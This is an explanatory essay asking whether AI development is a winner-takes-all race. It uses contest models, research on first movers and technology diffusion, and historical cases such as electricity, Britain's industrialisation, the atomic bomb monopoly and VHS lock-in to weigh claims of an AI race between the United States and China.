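# Is AI a race? When a technology is winner-takes-all and when its growth is gradual and shared

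## What does it mean to call a technology a race?

In discussions of AI policy, the "AI race" means the competition among companies and countries, above all between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems. The word "race" is a metaphor, but a good deal of policy depends on it. If AI development really is a race, a developer that spends a month on safety testing lets its rivals gain a month on it. In ordinary competition, that delay is a drawback like any other, which a government can weigh against the benefit of testing, as it does with drugs or cars.

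The United States government has chosen the first reading. On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan's introduction describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" that it must win "just like we won the space race". The White House expects whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits.

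Eight months earlier, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) had recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is a chapter of the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. It argued that some technologies have first-mover advantages, or benefits from being early, and that a country with a lead in those will shift the balance of power in its favour. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told the Reuters journalists Martina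 and Tong (2024) that China was already "racing towards AGI". A year later the commission put a recommendation on the technology race with China into a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so outsiders cannot tell what became of the AGI proposal.

President Trump has been blunter. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether it should, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). At a White House event on 29 September, he said there was no second place and a country would be either a winner or a loser, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Трамп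 заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026). The two governments had by then agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, but three days later The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Politicians from both parties talk about AI this way. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collected examples, including a warning from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. When the Action Plan appeared, The Hill found that most outside observers thought the administration wasn't exaggerating the race or its importance.

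In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even electricity, cars and computers had no winner in any sense that changed the balance of power. He thought AI would be a race only under special assumptions, chiefly that it starts improving itself so fast that a small lead becomes impossible to close.

### A finish line, and little for second place

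A contest is a race if it has a finish line, a point that settles the result, and whoever reaches it second gets much less than whoever reaches it first. Patents work this way under a first-to-file rule. If two inventors apply for the same invention a day apart, the first gets the patent and the second gets nothing. Two bakeries that open on the same street a day apart are not in a race, because both may do well and the later one may be the bigger in ten years.

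Economic growth has no finish line. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) remark in passing in *Against racing to AGI* that "there is no GDP race". Governments compare their GDP and would rather be ahead, but no level of output ends the comparison and makes the lead permanent. The only finish line Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can identify in AI is a state in which one party can dominate all the others. If AI cannot bring that about, they add, losing is much less frightening, because the losers stay free and may catch up.

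Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a finish line. They describe military AI as a growing set of dangerous capabilities, with no equivalent of the Moon landing in the space race. On their account, the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary lead to permanently disable the rival, by conquest or a credible threat of annihilation. Most voters probably don't picture this when a politician talks about winning.

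The Action Plan seems to fit this test poorly. Its goal is to have the largest AI ecosystem, and a country can lose its lead in size, so this is more like having the largest GDP than landing on the Moon first. The measures also resemble industrial policy. White House officials wrote that growth ultimately comes from the uses of technology, and many of their measures concern adoption, power supply and exports, which are sensible ways to do well in a competition that goes on indefinitely. The USCC's target, a working AGI, could at least count as a finish line.

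It also matters not to confuse hurrying with a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as behaviour: an actor races if the aim of getting there before others is what mainly drives its decisions about advanced AI. That is a reasonable definition of what the runners do, but people can run hard towards a line that is not there. Companies hurry because investors are impatient, or because everyone else seems to be hurrying. To find out whether the contest is a race one has to look at the incentives, and in particular at how much worse off a developer would be if it arrived six months after its rival. (Incentives are also the ground on which the researcher Katja Grace has denied that AI is an arms race.)

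### How steeply the prize falls

Few contests are as clear-cut as a patent, so it helps to have a measure of degree. Economists use the contest success function, a formula that Gordon Tullock applied to lobbying and Jack Hirshleifer to armed conflict. Call A's strength x and B's strength y. Then:

A's share of the prize = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

If the prize is indivisible, the same expression gives A's chance of getting all of it. Strength can stand for money, computing power or the quality of a model. The exponent m measures how much a difference in strength affects the outcome. At m = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which A holds 55 tickets and B holds 45, so A can expect 55% of the prize. At m = 10, with the same strengths, the ratio of A's share to B's is 55/45 raised to the tenth power, or about 7.4 to 1, which gives A 88%. As m grows without limit, A's share approaches 100%. The contest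 is then winner-takes-all, meaning that a small difference in performance decides who gets nearly the whole prize.

| m | A's share, with strengths of 55 and 45 | What A gains by going from 50 to 55 against a rival at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 2 percentage points |
| 2 | 60% | 5 percentage points |
| 5 | 73% | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 88% | 22 percentage points |
| 20 | 98% | 37 percentage points |

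The right-hand column measures the incentive to hurry as the share of the prize a developer gains by putting in a tenth more effort than an evenly matched rival. At m = 1 the gain is about two percentage points, and a developer might well decide that the extra effort isn't worth the money or the skipped safety testing. At m = 10 the gain is 22 points, and holding back looks reckless. The difference comes from the payoff, since the developers are equally ambitious in both rows.

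Trump's remark that a country will be a winner or a loser implies that m is enormous. Lomasky, in *America's AI Race*, thinks that being first has clear advantages but isn't winner-takes-all, which would make m modest. There is no agreed value of m for AI, and there may be no single value, because "prize" covers several things. Arbel and Tokson observe that users do not all choose the smartest system, since they also care about price, speed and reliability, which suggests a low m in the market for AI products. For control over a rival's weapons, m could be much higher.

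A high m is still not enough for a race, because the formula contains no finish line. Suppose that A and B, with strengths of 55 and 45, compete for the whole prize at m = 10. If they compete only once, B has a 12% chance of winning. If they compete for a new prize every year, with the same strengths and independent results, B has about a 72% chance of winning at least one of the first ten. A market can therefore be winner-takes-all in any given year and still have a different winner a few years later. The formula also takes the two strengths as given. If each prize makes its winner stronger for the next round, even a low m may eventually lead to dominance.

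### Terms for the possible outcomes

AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. It is the finish line that people propose most often, but where that line falls depends on who defines it. The USCC had in mind systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask only that a system match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that a few researchers maintain AGI has already arrived. If those researchers are right, reaching AGI has not given anyone command of the world.

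Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as large as the one between humans and frogs.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Writers call it fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems improve the next AI systems. A developer's lead is the time its rival needs to reach the developer's present level, and how much that lead matters depends partly on the speed of takeoff. A developer with a six-month lead will finish a three-month takeoff before its rival starts. In a ten-year takeoff, the same lead may give the developer little more than a somewhat better product.

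The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A holder who uses it may create a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to challenge it. That agency could be an AI system, a company or a world government. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power.

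### What the case for racing assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but before attacking the case for it they set out what its supporters have to believe:

1. AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
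4. Some other actor is racing too, or is likely to.

Feasibility is perhaps the easiest of these to grant, at least for the sake of argument. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that the estimated date has quickly moved earlier since then.

The claim about decisive advantage depends on three steps: AGI automates most or all labour, large numbers of AGI systems working together speed up the economy and technology enormously, and economic and technological superiority then becomes military superiority. Any of these steps could fail. For instance, a country's economy might grow quickly without its army becoming able to neutralise another country's nuclear weapons. But without this claim, there is no point at which one side wins the race. The other three claims describe a valuable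 technology that a rival also wants, and that description also fits semiconductors today and steel in the past.

People who worry about who holds the advantage mostly worry about authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI before authoritarian states. The usual fear is that a dictatorship would use its superiority to make its rule permanent and worldwide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as a question of national self-interest. A moral case for racing would also have to show that the world as a whole would be much better off if one's own side won.

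There is less public evidence that others are racing than official statements suggest. Helberg was sure that China was racing, but a freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the commission's proposal "threadbare". In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that a race to AGI was under way, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That could change, because talk of a race can help to start one. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country sees the other's extra investment as a threat and invests more in response, and both then treat each round as proof that the race was real all along. Believing in a race can therefore make two governments hurry, but it does not give whichever arrives first a decisive advantage.

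## Why did most transformative technologies have no lasting winner?

If anyone won the electricity race, it was Thomas Edison, who opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that Edison won little besides money. His descendants don't rule the world, and Menlo Park, the New Jersey village where he had his laboratory, did not become a center of world power. The United States got no special advantage from his being American, either. Every developed country has electricity today, and China generates more of it than any other country.

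Cars had no lasting winner either. Karl Benz built an early one in Germany, Henry Ford later made them cheap in Detroit, and both men got rich. Their companies are still influential, but Alexander considers Toyota and Tesla equally important. It is hard even to say who came first in computers. Alexander's candidates range from Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 1830s, to Bill Gates, and most of the world's advanced chips now come from Taiwan, where none of the candidates lived. His exceptions to this pattern are mostly wartime weapons, above all nuclear bombs.

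Three cases chosen to support an argument don't prove much. Asking who won also conflates inventors, companies and countries, which can fare differently. For example, if one Detroit company loses its customers to another, the United States keeps the same lead over other countries.

### What inventors and first sellers keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much of an innovation's value goes to the innovator. If innovators can hold on to their gains, lower production costs should raise their profits. If rivals copy them quickly, prices fall along with costs and customers benefit instead. Using data on American business from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. That is an average, and even 2% of the value of personal computing is a very large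 sum. The country as a whole kept far more than its innovating companies did, because many of the customers who got the other 98% were Americans.

Marketing researchers used to think that companies gained a lot by being first to market. Surveys put pioneers' market share at about 30%, and a magazine found that 19 of the 25 brands that led their categories in 1923 still led them in 1983. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) doubted the surveys because they left out companies that had failed, and because successful companies tend to remember being first whether or not they were. In one widely used database, 52% of the firms called themselves pioneers.

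So they went back to articles and books written while each market was new, and traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found many forgotten leaders, such as Howard Johnson's, which a financial magazine in 1965 called the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

In the 36 product categories with an identifiable first seller, 47% of these pioneers had failed, meaning that they no longer sold the product under their original brand. Only 11% still led the market, and the average pioneer's market share was 10%. Among products launched after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years.

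Computers fit the pattern well. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe in 1951, IBM entered two years later, and by 1955 IBM dominated the market. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, ahead of Apple, which many people wrongly remember as the pioneer. IBM led the personal computer market by the time of the study, but has since left it.

A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47% failure rate was too high because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. The complaint is fair, and Golder and Tellis admit that they measured market share, not profit. But their choice of products probably lowered the rate, since they deliberately included famous pioneers and brands known for lasting.

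Golder and Tellis also studied early leaders, their term for the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow fast. These companies had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Only 8% of them failed, and 53% still led. The comparison with pioneers is biased in their favor, because a company must have beaten its first competitors to count as an early leader. Still, being ahead once a market gets big seems to be a far more lasting advantage than being first into a small one. Golder and Tellis attribute this to early leaders' willingness to commit large resources, which the pioneers often lacked.

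### How long other countries wait

The balance of power depends less on which company sells a technology than on how soon other countries get it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Records of first use are patchy, so they inferred the adoption date from how use grew afterwards. In their model, a country gains quickly from the first few versions of a technology it adopts and more slowly from later ones, so the bend in the growth curve indicates when adoption began.

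The average lag was 45 years, but lags varied widely. An earlier draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. They also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, and that this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, starting long before the internet or modern globalisation.

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, have brought the estimates up to date. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their results:

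| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | 10th to 90th percentile of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The lags are statistical estimates, so 4G can appear to reach some countries before it was invented. Part of the fall in lags may be an artefact, because no country can yet have waited 50 years for a technology from 2009, so the slowest countries may be missing from the last rows. But the drop from electricity to personal computers is too large for missing countries to explain.

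A country can have a technology without using it much, as when it has electricity but only one power station. The economists Comin and Mestieri separated arrival from intensity of use in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), with data on 25 technologies. Fink and colleagues follow their method and put use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones, though one of their regressions gives 44%. Among technologies invented before 1990, later inventions had wider gaps in use, even as the waiting times for technologies to arrive fell.

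Mobile networks are only weak evidence against this pattern. Developing economies are at 135% of the advanced level for 4G, but that figure is based on people within reach of a signal, whether or not they can afford a phone.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries' levels of use of a typical technology shrinks by about 4% a year, which halves it in about 17 years. They also found that much the same countries rank at the top for one technology after another. This second finding counts against the view that technologies have no winners, because a fairly stable group of countries gets most technologies early and uses them most, even though no country keeps electricity or cars to itself.

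### Why leads leak away

Copying usually costs less than discovery because a follower can skip the failed experiments that the first developer paid for. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists this among the advantages of entering late, along with knowing more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Some companies have made copying their strategy. Golder and Tellis mention that the Japanese electronics company Matsushita generally let Sony innovate and then competed on manufacturing and marketing, which earned it a nickname meaning "electronics that have been copied".

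Most technologies also improve in many small steps. A carmaker that is one step behind still has a usable car, only slightly worse than the leader's, and each new step gives it another chance to overtake. A leader can stay in front only by continuing to improve, as Gillette did with safety razors even when its new models took sales from its old ones. However, Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that even when a research contest has no finish line, one company tends to end up far ahead.

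An invention is rarely worth much by itself. Cars need roads, petrol stations and repair shops, and no single company or country owns all of these. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Edison could not have kept those gains for himself, because they depended on the work of thousands of engineers and managers unconnected to him.

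Finally, companies want to sell to foreign customers. A company that has already paid to develop a machine gives up revenue if it refuses to export it, and buyers learn from the machines they buy. Governments can try to stop this, as Britain did by banning the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843 and, for a long time, forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and helped build a spinning mill in Rhode Island from memory.

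### Power from wide adoption

Even when inventions spread this easily, some countries gain much more from them than others. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it adopts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, across its economy than on dominating the newest industries, which is a common explanation. Wide adoption depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers, and a country can achieve it without having made the original breakthrough.

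Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had an unusually large supply of mechanics who could fit machines into many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely and became the leading economy. In the late twentieth century, Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips that many Americans expected it to overtake them. Ding argues that it didn't because the United States used computers across more of its economy and trained more people to work with them.

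There are only three cases, and each has rival explanations. For example, Japan's property and stock markets crashed around 1990, which would have hurt its growth however many programmers it had. But the theory can explain why the country with the most impressive new industry sometimes falls behind, which the idea of a simple race cannot.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the same reasoning to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power slowly and through many uses at once, partly by making all of industry more productive. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, radio, better control of their guns and new propulsion for submarines, but it took decades to spread through their branches.

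Ding and Dafoe use Russia as an example of a country that was early and still fell behind. Its military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russian industry was weak in electrical technology, and the country's electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To separate the effect of this weakness from Russia's other problems, they also compare how the British and Russian navies adopted submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology.

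Alexander's remark that electricity left the balance of power unchanged therefore seems too strong. Ding and Dafoe argue that countries that are behind may never catch up, because building an electrical industry is harder than buying a generator. They disagree with scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and close military gaps. They expect AI's effects to be similarly gradual and to favour countries with a strong industrial base.

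### Britain and the Industrial Revolution

Britain is the best counterexample to Alexander, though he doesn't discuss it. It industrialised first, grew rich and came to rule about a quarter of the world's people. Its share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI.

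That figure looks too high for the period. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates are the usual source for such shares, put Britain at about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870, a threefold rise. Britain's share rose eightfold only if the count starts in about 1500, long before the steam engine. Growth rates also suggest the figure is too high. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives British growth per head as 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which multiplies income per head by about 2.3. For Britain's share of world output to rise eightfold, its share of the world's population would also have had to more than triple, and it came nowhere near that.

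A threefold rise is still large for a country with so few of the world's people, and Britain took advantage of it. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, British steamships helped defeat China, which had to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. India did not become independent until 1947. Industry was not the only cause of British rule there, since the East India Company had conquered Bengal before factories made much difference, but it made the empire far harder to resist.

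Other countries caught up with Britain fairly soon. By the late nineteenth century they were copying its methods, and by the early twentieth the United States had a higher income per head. Broadberry notes that the United States and Germany overtook Britain in good part because their workers moved out of farming later. Japan caught up from the second half of the nineteenth century, and South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore followed in the second half of the twentieth. Comin and Hobijn found that, as they grew, all of these countries sharply reduced the time they took to adopt new technologies.

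China and India took far longer to catch up. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* puts their combined share of world output below 20% by 1900 and below 9% by the 1970s, and dates the start of their recovery to the late 1980s. Much of the decline came from growth elsewhere, and bad government at home contributed. Slow adoption of technology also mattered. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries to the timing of adoption.

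Alexander is right that nobody won permanently, but a lead could last for generations and ruin a great many lives. Britain also started industrialising decades ahead of its rivals. The United States and Germany still overtook it, while the countries that suffered most had barely begun to industrialise a century after Britain. This history gives no reason to think that Britain would have lost its empire if it had got the steam engine six months later.

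## When has coming first been decisive?

If the United States had finished the atomic bomb six months later, the Second World War might well have ended without it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that the bomb was an exception because it had no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Enemies of the United States had planes only slightly less stealthy than its stealth bombers, but they had nothing beyond ordinary bombs when it built the atomic bomb.

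The nuclear bomb is a threshold technology, which a country either has or lacks. Stafford and Trager observe in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, that "almost building a weapon has little value". Stealth is graded, because a follower has a somewhat worse version of what the leader has. A country that has done nine-tenths of the work on a stealth aircraft probably has an aircraft that radar can detect from slightly further away.

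Alexander understates how large graded leads can be. The American F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter followed 34 years later, in 2017. But that lead only gave the United States better odds in particular wars, mostly against countries it would have beaten anyway, and never gave it any command over China.

### What the American monopoly achieved

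The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The historian Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted just over four years. For most of that time the Americans had very few bombs, as the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* records:

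| Year | American nuclear weapons | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. The department's count is probably more reliable, but by either count the arsenal became large only as the monopoly was ending.

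The United States also had trouble delivering its bombs, as the political scientist Paul Avey details in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Half of the runs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

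Alexander gives the bomb too much credit when he writes that this brief dominance was enough to win the Second World War. Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and Japan was losing badly. The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, but the Soviet Union also declared war on Japan on 8 August, and historians still argue about which shock did more to bring about the surrender. The bomb plausibly shortened a war that the United States was already winning and spared it an invasion of Japan. That was still an enormous benefit, and the Americans gained it about a month after their first test.

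The United States got much less out of the Soviet Union. American officials hoped the atomic bomb would make Stalin more pliable, but the Soviet side took a hard line at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, because Stalin feared that looking weak would invite more pressure. Soviet troops stayed in eastern Europe. Negotiations on international control of atomic energy began in 1946 and failed. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force, but also less willing to compromise.

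The biggest test came in Berlin. By 24 June 1948, fourteen months before it had an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union had cut all land routes from western Germany to the city. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from setting up a West German state. Truman sent 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviets probably knew that. The Western allies supplied Berlin by air until Stalin gave up in May 1949, and the West German state went ahead.

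Avey thinks that the US nuclear monopoly restrained the Soviets even though it didn't stop them from starting the Berlin blockade. They didn't jam the radars that guided the airlift, though they could have, and they let food and coal reach West Berlin from their own zone. They also made no preparations for a wider attack, although their army was much stronger than the Western forces in Europe. Avey admits that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders discussing a nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin, and they had other reasons to avoid a war. Still, his reading fits their behaviour. The monopoly may have limited how far Stalin would go, but it didn't let Truman dictate to him.

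### Why the United States didn't prevent a Soviet bomb

A country that alone has atomic weapons could in principle keep its monopoly by attacking, or threatening to attack, anyone who tries to build them. Winston Churchill proposed something close to this while out of office. According to *From the Ruins of the Reich* (Botting, 1985), he wanted to threaten Soviet cities with destruction, while the Soviets still had no bomb, unless they left Berlin and eastern Germany. The British and American governments opposed any retaliation.

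The idea of preventive war also had support among American officers. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini and concluded in 1947 that the country must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, marked the paragraphs that said this for the president's attention. Truman later called the theory behind preventive war foolish. When Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, publicly recommended such a war in 1950, the air force removed him from his post.

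Moral objections were only part of the reason the United States did not start a preventive war. A study for the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not defeat the country and might make its people more determined to fight. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American analysts thought it could conquer continental Europe in two to six months. The United States would therefore have lost the allies that the war was supposed to protect.

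Truman's advisers made much the same argument in *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950. They expected the Soviets to survive an atomic attack and then dominate most of Eurasia, and they doubted that anyone could build a decent international order after starting such a war. They were writing after the Soviet atomic test, but the American arsenal was smaller in 1947, so the military part of their argument would have been even stronger then.

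The Americans also thought they had more time. Houghton reports that intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders agreed that the Soviets would probably not have a bomb before 1953. By the time Anderson spoke out, the American monopoly had been over for a year. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for acting then: American superiority would never again be so useful, because 500 bombs could do as much decisive damage as 50,000, and a rival with a couple of hundred could already wreck American industry. On this view, a lead in bombs is worth most when the leader has enough to win a war and the follower does not yet have enough to retaliate. The United States may never have had such a period in the 1940s, because its planners doubted that their arsenal was enough.

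Stalin seems to have worried about a preventive American attack more than Truman considered one. After the Soviet test, Stalin said that if his bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union. American conduct in the Korean War suggests otherwise. By Holloway's account, the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December 1949, so the United States had an overwhelming advantage when the war began in June 1950. Truman never seriously considered using that advantage. Korea offered few good targets, an attack on China could have widened the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed.

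### Racing against Germany

The Americans had built the bomb in a hurry because of Germany. Scientists and administrators on the Manhattan Project firmly believed they were in a race with German physicists, according to OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a history published by the US Department of Energy. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt, and its researchers never achieved a chain reaction. They knew they could not separate the necessary isotopes in less than five years, according to *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* by the German broadcaster DW.

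General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that until he knew otherwise he had to assume Germany's best scientists were at work with the full support of their government and industry, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation recounts. The Alsos mission followed Allied troops to search German laboratories. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded only in November 1944 that the German programme was going nowhere, and according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the mission was not certain until the following spring.

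Groves was right that a German bomb in 1944 would have been a catastrophe for the Allies. But he misjudged Germany's program, and the United States spent about three years racing at full speed against a country that had stopped trying to build a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead was shorter with the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The United States tested a 10-megaton device on 1 November 1952, about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts. The Americans could not have exploited all of that time, because their first device weighed about 80 tons and no aircraft could have dropped it.

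The hydrogen bomb also had a threshold, since a design either worked or failed, but crossing it first did not give the United States a second monopoly. The Soviets already had atomic bombs, which served as a slightly worse version of the weapon, though Alexander says no such version exists. A country that can destroy central Washington has a good deal of protection against one that can destroy all of Moscow. Whether a technology's threshold matters therefore depends partly on what the rival already has.

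Later American leads went the same way. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, lists smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy among the advances that the Soviet Union eventually matched. He thinks the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. (Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence itself is a separate matter.)

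### How a market locks in

In some markets, a company's small lead can grow until rivals have no chance of catching up. The usual cause is a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Network effects are one source of what economists call increasing returns to adoption. Another is that producers learn to make a product better and more cheaply as they sell more of it.

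The economist Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article how increasing returns can lock a market into one product. Suppose that half of all buyers prefer product A and half prefer product B, and that they arrive in random order. Each buyer values the favourite product $4 more than the other one, but every earlier sale of a product makes it worth another 10 cents to everybody. Once A is more than 40 sales ahead, its larger user base is worth more than $4, so even people who would otherwise prefer B buy A. From then on everyone buys A and its lead can only grow. In general, lock-in begins when

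lead in users > strength of preference / benefit per extra user

With random arrivals, one product will eventually get that far ahead by luck, and it doesn't have to be the better product or the first. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, a year before JVC launched VHS, and lost. As more households bought VHS machines, rental shops stocked more VHS tapes, which persuaded more households to buy VHS. A product wins such a market by gaining a large enough lead in users, which may help explain why Golder and Tellis found early leaders so much more durable than pioneers.

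Economists disagree about how often lock-in leaves people with a bad product. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat a better layout designed by August Dvorak. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak and came partly from tests in which he had a stake. Lock-in can also be incomplete. If extra users stop adding value after the first million, two products can survive, and people who can easily use both don't need to choose. A new technology can also replace the winner, as the DVD replaced VHS.

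Patent law gives the whole prize to one claimant. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office, and Bell got the patent. His company largely controlled the American market until his main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of rivals then entered, and by 1907 they operated about half of the country's telephones. The Bell company regained its dominance by buying competitors and refusing many of them access to its long-distance lines, and it stayed dominant until the government broke it up in 1984. The patent protected the company for about 17 years. Its network helped it far more, but could not have grown so large without the patent.

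### When followers give up

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists built models of patent races to work out how hard companies would compete for such a prize. Glenn Loury's 1979 model is the simplest. Each company pays for research at the start, and the amount it spends determines its chance of making the invention in any short period, which Loury calls its rate. The first company to succeed takes everything. With two companies, each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined rate, as in the contest success function at m = 1. Luck therefore matters a lot, and a company with twice its rival's rate wins only two times out of three. Loury found that each company spends less as more rivals enter, but the invention tends to arrive sooner because more companies are looking for it. Their total spending is more than is best for society, since they duplicate much of each other's work. However,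 no company in the model ever falls behind, because past work doesn't affect its chances. A company that has failed for five years is as likely to succeed tomorrow as it was on its first day.

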